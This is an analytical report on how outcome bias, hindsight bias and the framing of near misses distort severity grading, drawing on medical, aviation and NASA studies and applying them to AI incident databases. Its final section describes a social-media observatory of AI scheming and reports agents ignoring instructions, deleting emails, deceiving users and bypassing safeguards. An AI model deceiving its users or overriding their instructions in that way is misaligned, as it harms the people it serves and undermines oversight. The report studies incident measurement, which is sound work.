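The outcome bias measured in the table has at least doubled since 1988, partly because Baron and Hershey's students rated both endings and could remember their first rating. Many said that they had repeated it, and 46.4% of the paired ratings were identical. Each repeated rating counts as zero bias and lowers the average, a problem that doesn't arise when each person reads only one ending. Baron and Hershey knew this, and accepted smaller effects because comparing each person's two ratings makes small effects easier to distinguish from noise.

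Another part of the rise in *d* from 0.53 to 1.10 comes from dividing by a smaller standard deviation. For the physician's decision, the difference in ratings between success and failure grew from 0.90 to 1.36 points. The standard deviation fell from about 1.70 to 1.25, mainly because the online participants agreed more closely about the successful operation. If their answers had varied as much as the students' did, *d* would have been 0.80. So only about half of the rise reflects a bigger effect of the ending on ratings.

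When each person rates both endings, researchers can also divide the average difference between the two ratings by how much that difference varies from person to person. Aiyer and colleagues' figure of 0.90 for the 1988 experiment as a whole is of this type and comes from the original test statistic. They calculated their figures for the bypass cases from the ordinary means and standard deviations. As a result, an average difference of 0.70 points gives a *d* of 0.90, while a larger difference of 0.90 points gives a *d* of only 0.53. It is therefore better to compare the two studies by their differences in points.

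Even the points aren't strictly comparable between the two studies. Baron and Hershey tested 20 students in person, and their estimates are so imprecise that the patient effect could be zero. They also reminded students to judge "the quality of thinking" behind each decision, a phrase missing from the question Aiyer and colleagues report. Aiyer and colleagues' online participants had to answer correctly whether the operation had succeeded before they could rate anything, and the researchers accept that this may have drawn attention to the outcome.

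The 2023 figures are the better guide for incident coding, because coders see only one ending for each incident. But they read many incidents in a row, some of which ended well and others badly. Two 2025 studies of medical errors presented cases this way.

### Doctors and pilots judging their peers

For *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (2025), van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues gave six fictional cases to 62 doctors in Rotterdam who supervise trainee general practitioners. In each case the trainee settled on one of two plausible diagnoses without checking the other. For example, a trainee gave a breathless patient antibiotics for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. In one version the antibiotics worked, and in the other the patient had a clot and got worse. Each supervisor read three cases that ended well and three that ended badly.

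The supervisors gave the trainees an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient did not. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the average grade for the same reasoning was a pass only when the patient recovered.

Supervisors also wrote feedback on each case and then scored the trainee again. Writing out their reasons did not change their scores. They made about 31% more criticisms after a bad ending, but the amount of praise stayed the same. Of all the feedback, 97% was about the trainee's reasoning rather than what happened to the patient. This is a problem for any database that relies on written justifications to guard against biased ratings, because the comments would look like fair criticism of the trainee's reasoning to anyone who hadn't seen the other version of the case.

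Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, used cases closer to real incident reports. They took 21 cases of harm under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing a temporary injury to a permanent one or the reverse. The reviewers, 112 practising anaesthesiologists, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. Cooper, in the conference report *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, says that the original cases came from a study of malpractice claims and that each reviewer saw only one version of a case.

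When Caplan and colleagues made a temporary injury permanent, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. When they made a permanent injury temporary, the share rose by 28 points. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs of cases. Even if permanent injuries follow worse care in real life, that can't explain the second result, because the case notes stayed the same when the ending changed. The patient was harmed in every version, so the effect doesn't depend on a contrast between harm and no harm.

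Cooper also describes a related study in which pairs of reviewers read the same claim files. Their agreement on whether care was appropriate was fair to good when the injury was permanent, but only slight when it was temporary. The higher agreement may simply reflect a shared tendency to condemn care that ended in permanent injury. If so, the study is a real case similar to the invented kappa example, in which a shared bias looks like reliability.

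Pilots have rated how much risk someone took, which is closer to potential severity. Walmsley and Gilbey (2019), in *Understanding the past*, studied pilots' judgments about flying into bad weather. Dolan's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (2019) reports that 142 pilots read about others who took off in doubtful weather though they were not qualified to fly on instruments. Some of these flights passed without incident. In others the pilot flew into cloud and either turned back safely or crashed.

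The participants thought that pilots who crashed had made worse decisions and taken more risk than those who landed uneventfully. They rated the close calls much like the uneventful flights. Turning back safely may show some skill, so it is reasonable to judge the pilot's decisions somewhat more kindly, but turning back can't reduce the risk the pilot took by setting off. The close-call ratings may be the most worrying result for severity coding, because a halted AI event resembles the flight that turned back.

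Walmsley and Gilbey tested hindsight bias separately. Another 62 pilots said how confident they were that each of three planned flights would end safely, turn back or crash. Ten days later they learned the endings and tried to recall their forecasts. For the safe flights and the crashes, they remembered being more confident in the actual ending than they had been. Walmsley warns against generalising far, because most of the participants flew small aircraft and had limited experience.

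A separate study by Martins and colleagues tested 60 pilots qualified to fly on instruments. Its four scenarios included continuing an approach despite heavy rain on the radar and landing in freezing rain without a report on braking conditions. According to Dolan (2024), in *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*, the pilots rated a decision as better and less risky when it ended well, and were more likely to say they would do the same. A wish to punish someone doesn't easily explain this last effect, since the pilots were predicting their own behaviour.

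### Blame, avoidability and the need to investigate

Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, asked several questions about the same incidents, so we can compare how much each answer changed with the outcome. They recruited 212 people through Twitter/X: 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare staff and 41 experts in patient safety or investigation. Everyone read about three fictional hospital incidents, involving a fall, an X-ray and a wrong dose, and the findings of an investigation. For each participant, one incident ended with little or no harm, one with severe harm and one with death.

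| Rating, from 1 to 5 | No or low harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff responsibility | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| Avoidability | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| Importance of investigating | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |

The rating for the importance of investigating rose most, but a rise in that rating is also the easiest to defend. Lea and colleagues argue that each incident offered the same lessons however it ended, since only chance separated the endings. That holds if organisations investigate only to learn, but Lea and colleagues also list accountability, compensation and repair as reasons to investigate, and a death matters more for those. The rise therefore reflects both outcome bias and a reasonable response to greater harm.

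Avoidability ratings did not differ between the versions. In every version, something had gone wrong and investigators had already listed the contributing causes, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Fischhoff. Lea and colleagues suggest that hindsight bias may have raised all the avoidability ratings. Their data can't confirm this because no group judged the situation before anything went wrong.

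Participants could also choose up to five of eight recommendations for preventing a repeat. The number of punitive choices rose from 42 after little or no harm to 67 after a death. Punitive choices were still a small minority, and there was no significant change in a score of how far participants' choices targeted the system rather than individuals.

The ending's effect on responsibility ratings was real but small, at about a quarter of a point. The rater's background mattered more. Members of the public rated staff a full point more responsible than experts without a clinical background did, and having been a victim of an incident, or having a close relative who was, added half a point. If coders of AI incidents differ this much, changing coders partway through a database could cause a larger jump in its grades than any ending would.

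A smaller study suggests that practical advice may also stay fairly stable once the outcome is known. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) had doctors discuss a psychiatric case in groups and revealed halfway through that it had ended in a suicide, a homicide or no serious incident. The doctors kept the treatment plans they already favoured but changed how they saw the case. Those told of a homicide began to stress passages about danger to others that they had given less attention before, much as Fischhoff's students reweighed the facts about the Gurkha war. These results are preliminary and come from only ten participants. The doctors may also have been reluctant to change a plan they had already stated aloud.

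### How much expertise helps

Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise in patient safety reduces outcome bias without removing it, but their evidence for the reduction is weaker than this suggests. Experts held staff less responsible overall, at 2.82 for those with a clinical background and 2.66 for those without, compared with 3.67 for the public. This doesn't show that experts are less biased by outcomes, because someone can blame staff less in general and still react just as strongly to a death.

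The punitive recommendations give a more direct test. Between the mildest ending and death, the share of people recommending at least one punitive measure rose from 25% to 34% among the public, from 13% to 25% among healthcare staff and from 15% to 24% among experts. The experts' rise was about as large as the public's, but it amounted to only four people, from six of the 41 experts after the mildest ending to ten after a death. Lea and colleagues set out to test whether expertise reduces the bias, but these numbers are too small to settle the question.

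The studies of doctors and pilots give little reason to think that expertise protects against outcome bias. Van Sassen's supervisors averaged almost 20 years of experience as specialists, and Caplan's reviewers were judging work in their own field. Martins and colleagues found no difference in outcome bias between pilots with more than 2,000 hours in command and less experienced ones, but with 60 pilots in all, they could have missed a modest difference.

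Experience in a field also doesn't necessarily give people practice at setting outcomes aside. Few doctors or pilots get regular feedback on how they would have judged a case that ended differently, and incident coders get none. Hiring better informed coders should improve estimates of what an agent could have done, but the evidence here doesn't suggest that it would stop outcomes from affecting their ratings.

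### What this implies for severity grades

The experiments used different scales, but dividing each shift by the length of its scale allows a rough comparison.

| Judgment | Study | Better ending | Worse ending | Shift as share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the decision | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.78 | 0.68 | 18% lower |
| Quality of clinical reasoning | van Sassen and colleagues | 6.26 | 5.25 | 11% lower |
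| Importance of investigating | Lea and colleagues | 4.09 | 4.73 | 16% higher |
| Staff responsibility | Lea and colleagues | 2.99 | 3.25 | 7% higher |
| Decision maker's responsibility | Aiyer and colleagues | 6.01 | 5.51 | 8% lower |
| Avoidability | Lea and colleagues | 4.02 | 3.98 | About 1% lower |

Ratings of how well someone decided shifted in a consistent direction, but ratings of responsibility did not. Lea's participants assigned more responsibility after a death, while Aiyer's assigned less after a failed operation. This may be because "responsible" can mean blame for causing an incident or credit for a decision that worked. "Severity" is at least as ambiguous, so the wording of a severity form could affect the size of the bias, or at least of the apparent bias.

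If a bad ending shifted potential severity grades as much as it shifted ratings of decisions, reasoning and staff responsibility, it would add between a quarter and three quarters of a grade on a five-grade scale. In whole grades, that could mean between one in four and three in four events moving up by one. This is an order-of-magnitude guess, because people may not grade events the way they rate doctors.

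Knowing the outcome might change severity ratings of AI incidents less because there may be nobody to blame. Most of these experiments asked people to judge a person, and some of the effect may come from wanting someone to answer for the harm. A coder grading a software agent may feel less of that. But Fischhoff's experiment on the Gurkha war didn't ask people to judge anyone, and knowing the outcome still changed the probabilities they gave. It also changed the pilots' ratings of risk. Potential severity depends on probabilities too, so ratings of it should show that part of the bias.

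Potential severity also depends on the size of the possible loss, and none of these experiments tested whether knowing the ending changes how large people judge that loss to be. For example, someone who reads that an agent deleted only a few hundred emails might think that losing the whole inbox would not have been so bad.

It is also unclear which grades would be wrong. Aiyer and colleagues point out that neither their study nor Baron and Hershey's included people who read no ending. The gap between good and bad endings could therefore mean that coders rate halted events too low, disasters too high, or both. Any of these would put halted events too far below disasters in a ranking. But an agency that uses a fixed threshold, such as investigating everything graded 4 or above, needs to know which of these is true. If coders only overrate disasters, the agency is already investigating the right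 halted events and is wasting time on some of the disasters.

These experiments probably overstate the bias to expect in incidents that are easy to judge, because their cases were hard. Baron and Hershey picked a death rate that made the choice difficult, and van Sassen and colleagues wrote cases with two plausible diagnoses. An ending can sway people more when the facts leave them undecided. A coder who reads that an agent had permission to delete every backup has less to be undecided about than one who reads only that the agent "behaved unexpectedly". News reports of halted events are often vague about permissions and safeguards, so the bias may be strongest where coders have the least information.

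Most of the cases were also short and fictional, and many participants were students or people recruited online. Lea and colleagues found that answers to every question varied with which of the three incidents people read about, and the replication by Aiyer and colleagues used only one story. The best evidence against these doubts comes from Caplan's anaesthesiologists, who judged cases drawn from real claims in their own specialty and whose judgments still shifted by about 30 percentage points. But they used their own sense of reasonable practice, without a written scale, and the ratings of coders who have definitions for each grade might shift less.

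## Studies of near misses in spaceflight, aviation and hospitals

The pilots who judged a flight that turned back much like an uneventful one were misreading a near miss, a mistake that risk researchers have studied in several industries. Three things can go wrong with a near miss: staff may not report it, so no coder sees it; a coder may grade it too low; or an organisation may grade it fairly and then change nothing. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others, since a hospital where staff report few near misses may still grade those few well. None of the studies below involved AI incidents, and most of the judgments they collected only resemble severity grades.

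### A space project with three endings

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a space project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure.

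That pattern is hard to justify, whether or not outcomes should affect the ratings. If people should judge a manager only by what the manager knew, all three ratings should match. If the outcome is evidence about the manager's decisions, a near miss provides almost as much evidence as a failure, because something went wrong in both and luck made the difference. The manager with the near miss should therefore be rated close to the one who failed. Participants seem instead to have treated anything short of failure as a success.

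The study is indirect evidence about grading, because participants rated a person rather than an event. Dillon and Tinsley were mainly concerned that if nobody holds the manager to account for a near miss, both the manager and the organisation lose a chance to learn from it.

### Feeling safer at the same odds

Dillon and Tinsley's second set of studies looked at what people do after hearing about near misses. Students entered a vehicle's daily operations on a computer. They could consult estimates of wheel damage and received payoffs for their results. Screenshots from one experiment show that all participants saw data on failures, but only one group read a final paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information chose a riskier option, apparently because they felt less at risk. These studies measured people's next risky choice, not whether anyone fixed the fault behind a near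 miss.

Dillon and Tinsley distinguish felt risk, which is how dangerous a situation seems, from calculated risk, which is the statistical chance of failure that a person can work out from the data. They conclude that near misses lower felt risk without necessarily lowering people's estimates of the probability of failure. They speculate that this happens because felt risk comes from associations, while calculated risk comes from following rules.

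The researchers also considered whether participants were learning from evidence, as the coder in the Beta example does after seeing a barrier work once. That would be reasonable up to a point. But someone who has learned that failure is less likely should lower their estimate of its probability, and participants' estimates did not clearly change.

A coder who picks a grade from 1 to 5 without calculating is probably reporting something close to felt risk. This is another reason to doubt that a fixed estimate of the odds would correct the grade.

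In *Close encounters*, an article on disaster preparedness, Dillon believes that near misses change people's sense of the danger or the consequences, through memory, but not their estimate of how likely the event is. In the formula for potential severity, this would shrink the *L*s and leave each *p* unchanged. In the invented inbox case, a coder who keeps the careful reader's probabilities but comes to rate the loss of everything at 40 units instead of 100 gets a potential severity of 7.6 units instead of 13.6. This error is about as large as the one from hindsight bias in the same example, and checking the coder's probabilities would not reveal it.

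### Disasters that "almost happened"

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that whether a near miss makes people feel safer depends on how they interpret it. People who took a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and made riskier decisions, such as doing nothing to prepare. Being able to see it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect and encouraged people to take precautions. The pattern held for household decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of real expertise.

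Dillon calls a near miss resilient if it reassures people and vulnerable if it alarms them. Many events can be interpreted either way. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, one resident may conclude that the city can cope with hurricanes, and another that the city was lucky.

The studies of good and bad endings left open whether people rate near misses too low or disasters too high. A later pair of experiments, in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), helps answer that question. The first experiment gave people a hurricane threat and varied what they knew about an earlier one. People who had read about a near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than people who had read about a near miss with conspicuous bad consequences. They were also less likely to protect themselves than people who had read nothing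 about a near miss. This last group is the baseline the earlier studies lacked, and the comparison with it shows that, at least in this setting, the harmless ending made people less likely to protect themselves.

Participants' general appetite for risk was the same in every group, but those who read about the clean near miss felt more optimistic, which partly explained why they took less protective action. A coder could therefore take a halted event too lightly without being reckless. However, the experiment measured protective action, so applying its results to severity ratings requires a further inference.

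Evidence from a real pair of storms is less clear. Dillon describes a 1998 study by Dow and Cutter of people in South Carolina who had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in their decisions. Some residents may have seen Bertha as a false alarm and others as a narrow escape, and the two readings could have cancelled out. The effect of near misses may also be weaker when people's own homes are at stake than in an experiment.

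### How an incident summary can set the grade

Coders usually work from someone's account of an AI incident, and the person or program that wrote it had to choose whether to present a near miss as harm avoided or as harm that almost happened. For example, if a self-driving car runs a red light and a pedestrian jumps clear, the account could say "the pedestrian avoided the car and was unhurt" or "the car almost hit the pedestrian, who jumped clear." The experiments suggest that a coder would feel more danger in the second sentence. The word "almost" matters even to an unbiased coder using CSET's first scale, which counts near harm, because the coder has to learn from the account that near harm occurred.

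The word "almost" can also be informative, since the reporter may have seen how close the car came. A coder with nothing else to go on would be right to use it, but can't tell whether it reflects a measured distance or the reporter's tendency to dramatize.

Adding "could have" or "almost" to every summary would not fix this, because it would raise the grades of trivial events along with serious ones. Nearly anything could have been worse. Tinsley and colleagues showed that such a reading leads people to take more precautions, but not that it leads them to estimate danger accurately. A better summary would include the facts that make "almost" true or false, such as the car's speed, the pedestrian's distance from it, and whether anything besides the jump would have prevented the injury. Dillon argues that in public warnings, facts about costs and probabilities may not be enough to make people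 act, because people who have experienced different near misses will weigh the same facts differently. Those who feel reassured may also need to be told what harm was possible. For a severity coder, this means stating the possible harm explicitly, next to the facts that bear on its likelihood.

### What airlines learned from, 1990 to 2007

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence on acting comes from American airlines. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, analysed data from 1990 to 2007 with fixed-effects Poisson regressions. A Poisson regression predicts how many times a rare event, such as an accident, will happen. In simplified form:

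log(expected number of events) = airline's own level + β × past near misses + other terms

The fixed effect is the airline's own level, which accounts for lasting differences between carriers, so the model compares each airline with itself at other times. If β is negative, an airline tends to have fewer bad events after more near misses, which the researchers interpret as learning.

Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the possible danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. In Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, Madsen says that people learn from a near miss only if it belongs to a recognised category and they know that this category has caused accidents before.

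In March 2000, Southwest Flight 1455, a Boeing 737, ran off the end of a fairly short runway at Burbank, California, broke through a metal blast fence, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. The pilots had made a steep, fast approach of a kind that had worked before. Investigators concluded that there would probably have been no accident if the runway had been longer and everything else the same. Georgetown University calls this "normalization of deviance", in which a risky practice becomes routine because nothing bad seems to follow. Anyone rating the earlier landings by their outcomes would have given them all the lowest severity grade.

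The airlines may have been right to focus on near misses with obvious danger, since those may really be the more dangerous ones. Madsen and colleagues reply that several contributing factors can combine to cause an accident on a less lucky day. That is surely true of some of these events, but a regression on whole categories cannot identify which ones. The results are also open to doubt on statistical grounds, because an airline that has just had an unusually bad run of accidents will tend to do better afterwards whether or not it learns anything, and because accidents are so rare that a small improvement after benign-looking near misses could be hard to detect.

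The study measured change in safety performance, not whether airlines reported their near misses or how they graded them. An airline might have recorded a steep landing, graded it correctly and left the procedure unchanged, or it might never have considered the landing an event. In The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), Madsen says that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry. If he is right, other industries probably overlook more of the near misses that look benign. AI developers may find Madsen's two conditions especially hard to meet, because many of the ways an agent can go wrong are too new to have a category or a history of accidents.

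Madsen also worked on a study of how NASA classified its own close calls, which is closer to severity grading. The study used a database of in-flight anomalies on unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. According to Design World, an engineering magazine, NASA was better at recognising near misses, rather than treating them as successes, when its leaders stressed both the project's significance and the importance of safety. That emphasis was not randomly assigned, and leaders may have talked more about safety when engineers were already worried. Still, the finding suggests that recognition can change, which is encouraging for anyone who writes instructions for coders.

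### What nurses leave unreported

*Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* describes a survey of 2,200 operating room nurses in China. Of these, 1,551 (70.5%) said they had seen at least one near miss around an operation in the past twelve months. The most common kind was a miscount of instruments, sponges or needles. Of the 1,551 nurses who had seen a near miss, 478 (30.8%) had formally reported at least one.

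The share of near misses reported is probably lower than 30.8%, because a nurse who saw eight and reported one counts as having reported. The survey recorded numbers in bands, which allows a rough estimate of that share.

| Number of near misses | Nurses who saw this many | Nurses who reported this many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 325 | 198 |
| 2–5 | 827 | 261 |
| 6–10 | 356 | 19 |
| More than 10 | 43 | 0 |

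If each answer is counted as the middle of its band, and the top band as 11, there were about 6,500 sightings and 1,260 reports, or roughly one report for every five sightings. Even with the lowest possible number of sightings and the highest possible number of reports, reports equal only 37% of sightings. Some of the gap is not underreporting, because two nurses can see the same miscount and only one needs to report it. Nurses may also misremember a year's worth of events.

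The survey did not ask about harmful events, so these figures cannot show whether nurses report near misses less often. Interviews suggest that lack of harm is one reason errors go unreported. In *Fix and forget or fix and report*, one nurse describes picking up the wrong bag of intravenous fluid on a hectic shift, noticing, and putting it back. Officially that called for an incident report, but staff "would drown in paperwork" if they followed the rule. The researchers comment that the lack of harm helped to justify moving on without a report. Another participant said that when a doctor wrote an order in the wrong patient's chart, nurses would just phone the doctor, and would file a report only if something had happened as a result.

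People judge how serious an event is when they decide whether to report it, so the first two problems partly overlap. The nurses interviewed for *Understanding nurses' experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* saw near misses as part of the daily routine and did not realise how serious they were. One nurse with 12 years of experience had come to regard problems she habitually overlooked as "not big things". Another complained that there were no clear criteria for telling a big mistake from a small one. In effect, nurses grade their own mistakes without a scale, and those they grade as minor go unreported. The interviews do not establish how often this happens.

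*Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* reports that most nurses could not tell near misses, adverse events and hazards apart, and that they clearly preferred first-order problem solving (fixing the immediate problem) to second-order problem solving (dealing with its cause). For example, a nurse who swaps a wrong bag of fluid fixes the immediate problem, but leaves its cause in place if two similar bags still hang side by side in the store room.

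Lea and colleagues' question about the importance of investigating comes closest to a direct comparison of harmless and harmful hospital incidents, but it also concerns action. These studies do not measure how consistently hospital reviewers grade the potential harm of the same near miss. Such measurements would be more useful for severity coding than any of these findings.

Reporting errors and grading errors can hide each other in an average severity grade. Suppose that of 100 near misses, 20 should be graded 4 and 80 should be graded 1, for an average of 1.6. Staff report 15 of the serious ones and 16 of the trivial ones, and coders grade each serious one 3 and each trivial one 1. The average in the database is 1.97, which is higher than the true average even though five serious events are missing and the other 15 are graded too low. The average is a poor way to check whether a database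 omits or underrates serious near misses.

### Near misses that deserve a low grade

The nurse with the wrong bag has a point. She noticed the mistake herself before the fluid reached a patient, and catching such mistakes is part of a trained nurse's job. If organisations treated every such catch as a narrow escape, staff would have less time for the dangerous ones, and coders would give high severity grades to events that a working system had dealt with.

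According to Georgetown University, no two aircraft collided on a taxiway during a month of surveillance at four American airports, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision.

| Airport | Aircraft interactions | Within three seconds | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 253,360 | 21 | 8.3 |
| John F. Kennedy, New York | 148,883 | 8 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 64,607 | 6 | 9.3 |
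| Memphis | 16,433 | 5 | 30.4 |

Madsen and colleagues ask whether Atlanta's figures reflect a greater risk of collision or greater skill at handling aircraft close together. Atlanta had the most close calls partly because it is busy. Its rate per interaction was slightly below that of Minneapolis–St. Paul, and Memphis had by far the highest rate, although its five events are too few to be sure of that ranking. The same caution applies to AI incidents, because a widely used system will have more near misses than a rarely used one even if it is safer.

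The absence of collisions in the 40 close calls doesn't establish that they were benign. If each had a 7% chance of ending in a collision, a run of 40 without one would still happen about one time in twenty. Ruling out a danger of that size requires other evidence, such as how rarely aircraft collide on taxiways elsewhere.

A more direct method is to estimate how likely an accident was, given what had already gone wrong. *The fair reward problem* (2019) describes this approach to accident precursors in critical industries such as nuclear power, where a near miss counts as closer when the conditional probability of an accident is higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nurse picks up the wrong fluid, which would do 100 units of harm if it reached the patient, and that two further checks remain, each of which misses one error in ten. If the checks fail independently, the chance of harm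 was 0.01 and the expected loss was 1 unit. A pedestrian who jumps clear of a car at the last second might have had an even chance of being hit, which makes the expected loss 50 units for the same possible harm. The pedestrian's near miss therefore deserves a high severity grade and the nurse's error does not, although nobody was hurt in either event.

The low figure for the nurse depends on the checks being independent. On a hectic shift, whatever made her pick up the wrong bag may also make her colleague skim the label. If the second check misses half the errors that get past the first, the expected loss rises from 1 unit to 5. A coder should give credit for safeguards that the event never reached only if there is some reason to think they would have worked under the same conditions.

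*Near Misses as Signals of System Vulnerability in Thoracic Surgery* treats near misses as early signs of stress in a system, on the grounds that smaller failures usually come before serious harm. That may be true, but it doesn't tell a coder much about any single event. A grade for potential severity depends on how often missed cues lead to disaster, which could be rare even if most surgical disasters follow a missed cue. The review also counts an event as a near miss if staff intercepted it before permanent injury, so a patient who had trouble breathing for a day could qualify. A severity coder should record that as actual harm, and near-miss rates are not comparable across studies with such different definitions.

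Grading by conditional probability measures how close an accident came but not how bad it would have been. *The fair reward problem* makes this criticism of nuclear regulation, which relies on the estimated frequency of accidents that damage a reactor's core. The paper argues that regulation could account more systematically for the severity of such accidents, which varies with the site and the design. For example, two reactors can come equally close to core damage even though far more people live downwind of one of them.

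## Media attention and the rating of viral chatbot outputs

Thousands of people may have mocked or condemned a viral chatbot reply before anyone grades its severity, whereas hospital staff leave many near misses unreported, so coders never see them. That attention could raise the reply's grade by getting it into a database, by shaping the accounts a coder reads, or by making it feel serious because the coder has already heard of it. The evidence on database entry comes from AI incident databases, but the evidence on written accounts and familiarity comes from experiments on disasters, diseases and corporate wrongdoing, so applying it to AI incidents is an inference.

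Attention to a chatbot's output should affect its severity rating only if it spreads the harm or reveals something about the system. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, the harm grows with the number of people who read and believe the accusation, so a grade for actual severity should account for reach. If people share the same reply as a warning, with the name blacked out, the extra readers don't add to the harm. Publicity can also produce evidence, for example when other users ask the same question and get the same answer, which suggests that the fault is common.

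### Which outputs get into a database

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and their 4,743 reports. Each incident had between 1 and 58 reports, with an average of about five. The database includes only incidents with at least one public report, so it omits dangerous chatbot replies that nobody wrote about.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, collected incidents from social media and found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of them. They argue that journalists favour events that are novel, emotive or measurably harmful, and that technical misbehaviour by an AI agent is seldom any of these. Part of the gap may reflect the database's scope, since it covers harm and near harm, and many of the social media incidents did little damage.

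The media's selection of incidents doesn't change any single incident's grade, but it can change averages and trends. MIT noted that severity rose over seven years in its tracker's category for toxic and malicious content, with fewer "negligible" grades each year. Chatbots and other systems may have become more harmful, or milder cases may have stopped making the news as people got used to them, and the grades alone don't show which.

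Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The model found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Several suicides of chatbot users became major news stories during this period. More harm, more users or more press interest could have produced the rise.

The entries also differed greatly in size. Six of the twelve from 2025 were individual cases, three were safety tests, and three were composites based on sources such as a warning from the American Psychological Association. The model's estimate for all twelve was between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, so a few entries must account for nearly all of them. An entry's prominence is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it represents.

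### How the Loss of Control Observatory scores posts

Collecting incidents from social media makes a database depend on what people choose to post instead of on journalists. Shaffer Shane and colleagues built the Loss of Control Observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience to look for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions.

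The Observatory collects posts from X that mention an AI system and include either an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. Each post must also contain a word related to scheming, a word expressing shock or fear, such as "terrifying" or "yikes", or one of certain emoji. Calm posts can still qualify, because the scheming list includes ordinary words like "problem" and "delete". The shock words widen the search but also make an alarmed post more likely to qualify than a calm post about the same behaviour.

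Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, this search found 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded 94.6% of them, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5. After grouping posts about the same event, the researchers counted 698 incidents.

The score combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour, as these grades show.

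| Score | Evidence | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A claim with no transcript or screenshot | Not a factor |
| 5 | Clear, but may be partial or raise doubts about credibility | May be minor |
| 6 | Strong and credible | Limited in scope or severity |
| 7 | Strong and verifiable | Significantly misaligned or notably covert |
| 8 | Strong and direct | More severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert |

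An incident could score 5 with a complete transcript of an agent making a trivial change without permission, or with a partial screenshot of an agent deceiving its user for months. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. Most incidents therefore received the score at which strength of evidence and seriousness of behavior are hardest to tell apart.

Publicity could raise this score even if no one overreacts. When a post goes viral, people ask for the full transcript and sometimes investigate, which improves the evidence without changing the behaviour being scored. A higher score is then appropriate for the score's stated purpose of helping decide what to investigate further. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say it is not an absolute measure of severity or likelihood.

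They have the model separately score the severity of actual harm from 0 (none) to 6 (catastrophic), mostly by how much work it took to put things right. However, the format for the model's answer offers only five levels, leaving out "very low" and "catastrophic".

The word "severity" can still mislead readers of the Observatory's later figures. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, and that most of the incidents in its records caused no significant harm while a growing proportion were classed as higher severity. The classification reflected the degree of deception or misalignment, so an incident could be rated as higher severity even if it caused little harm.

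The researchers noticed inflated scores in early tests and added safeguards to the model's instructions. The model must choose the lower score when unsure and treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. Jokes, memes and promotional posts get 0 unless they contain credible evidence. Before giving a 7 or more, the model must check whether a sceptical safety researcher would find the incident genuine and noteworthy. It must also score the behaviour and ignore the user's alarm, under the instruction "Don't double-count drama".

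Most of these rules lower scores in general. Only the one about drama directly addresses the difference in scores between an alarmed post and a calm post about the same behaviour, and a language model may not follow it perfectly. On 52 test posts, two experts agreed at a weighted kappa of 0.70, and Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77. The experts had read the same commentary as the model, so if its alarmed tone had influenced all three, these figures would not have been lower. Scoring the same transcripts without the commentary would better test whether alarm affects the ratings.

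### When many people report the same event

Attention can also raise a score when posts about the same incident are grouped. Shaffer Shane and colleagues kept one post to represent each incident, either the one with the highest score or, where they could identify it, the original first-person report. Their appendix records only one manual override, for Summer Yue's deleted emails, which had 112 posts. The highest-scored post represented every other group, though in some groups it may also have been the original.

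Taking the highest of several scores tends to overstate the true one. Suppose each post's score is the incident's true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. For an incident with n posts,

expected highest score = true score + cₙσ

where cₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Posts about the incident | cₙ |
|---|---|
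| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 1.87 |

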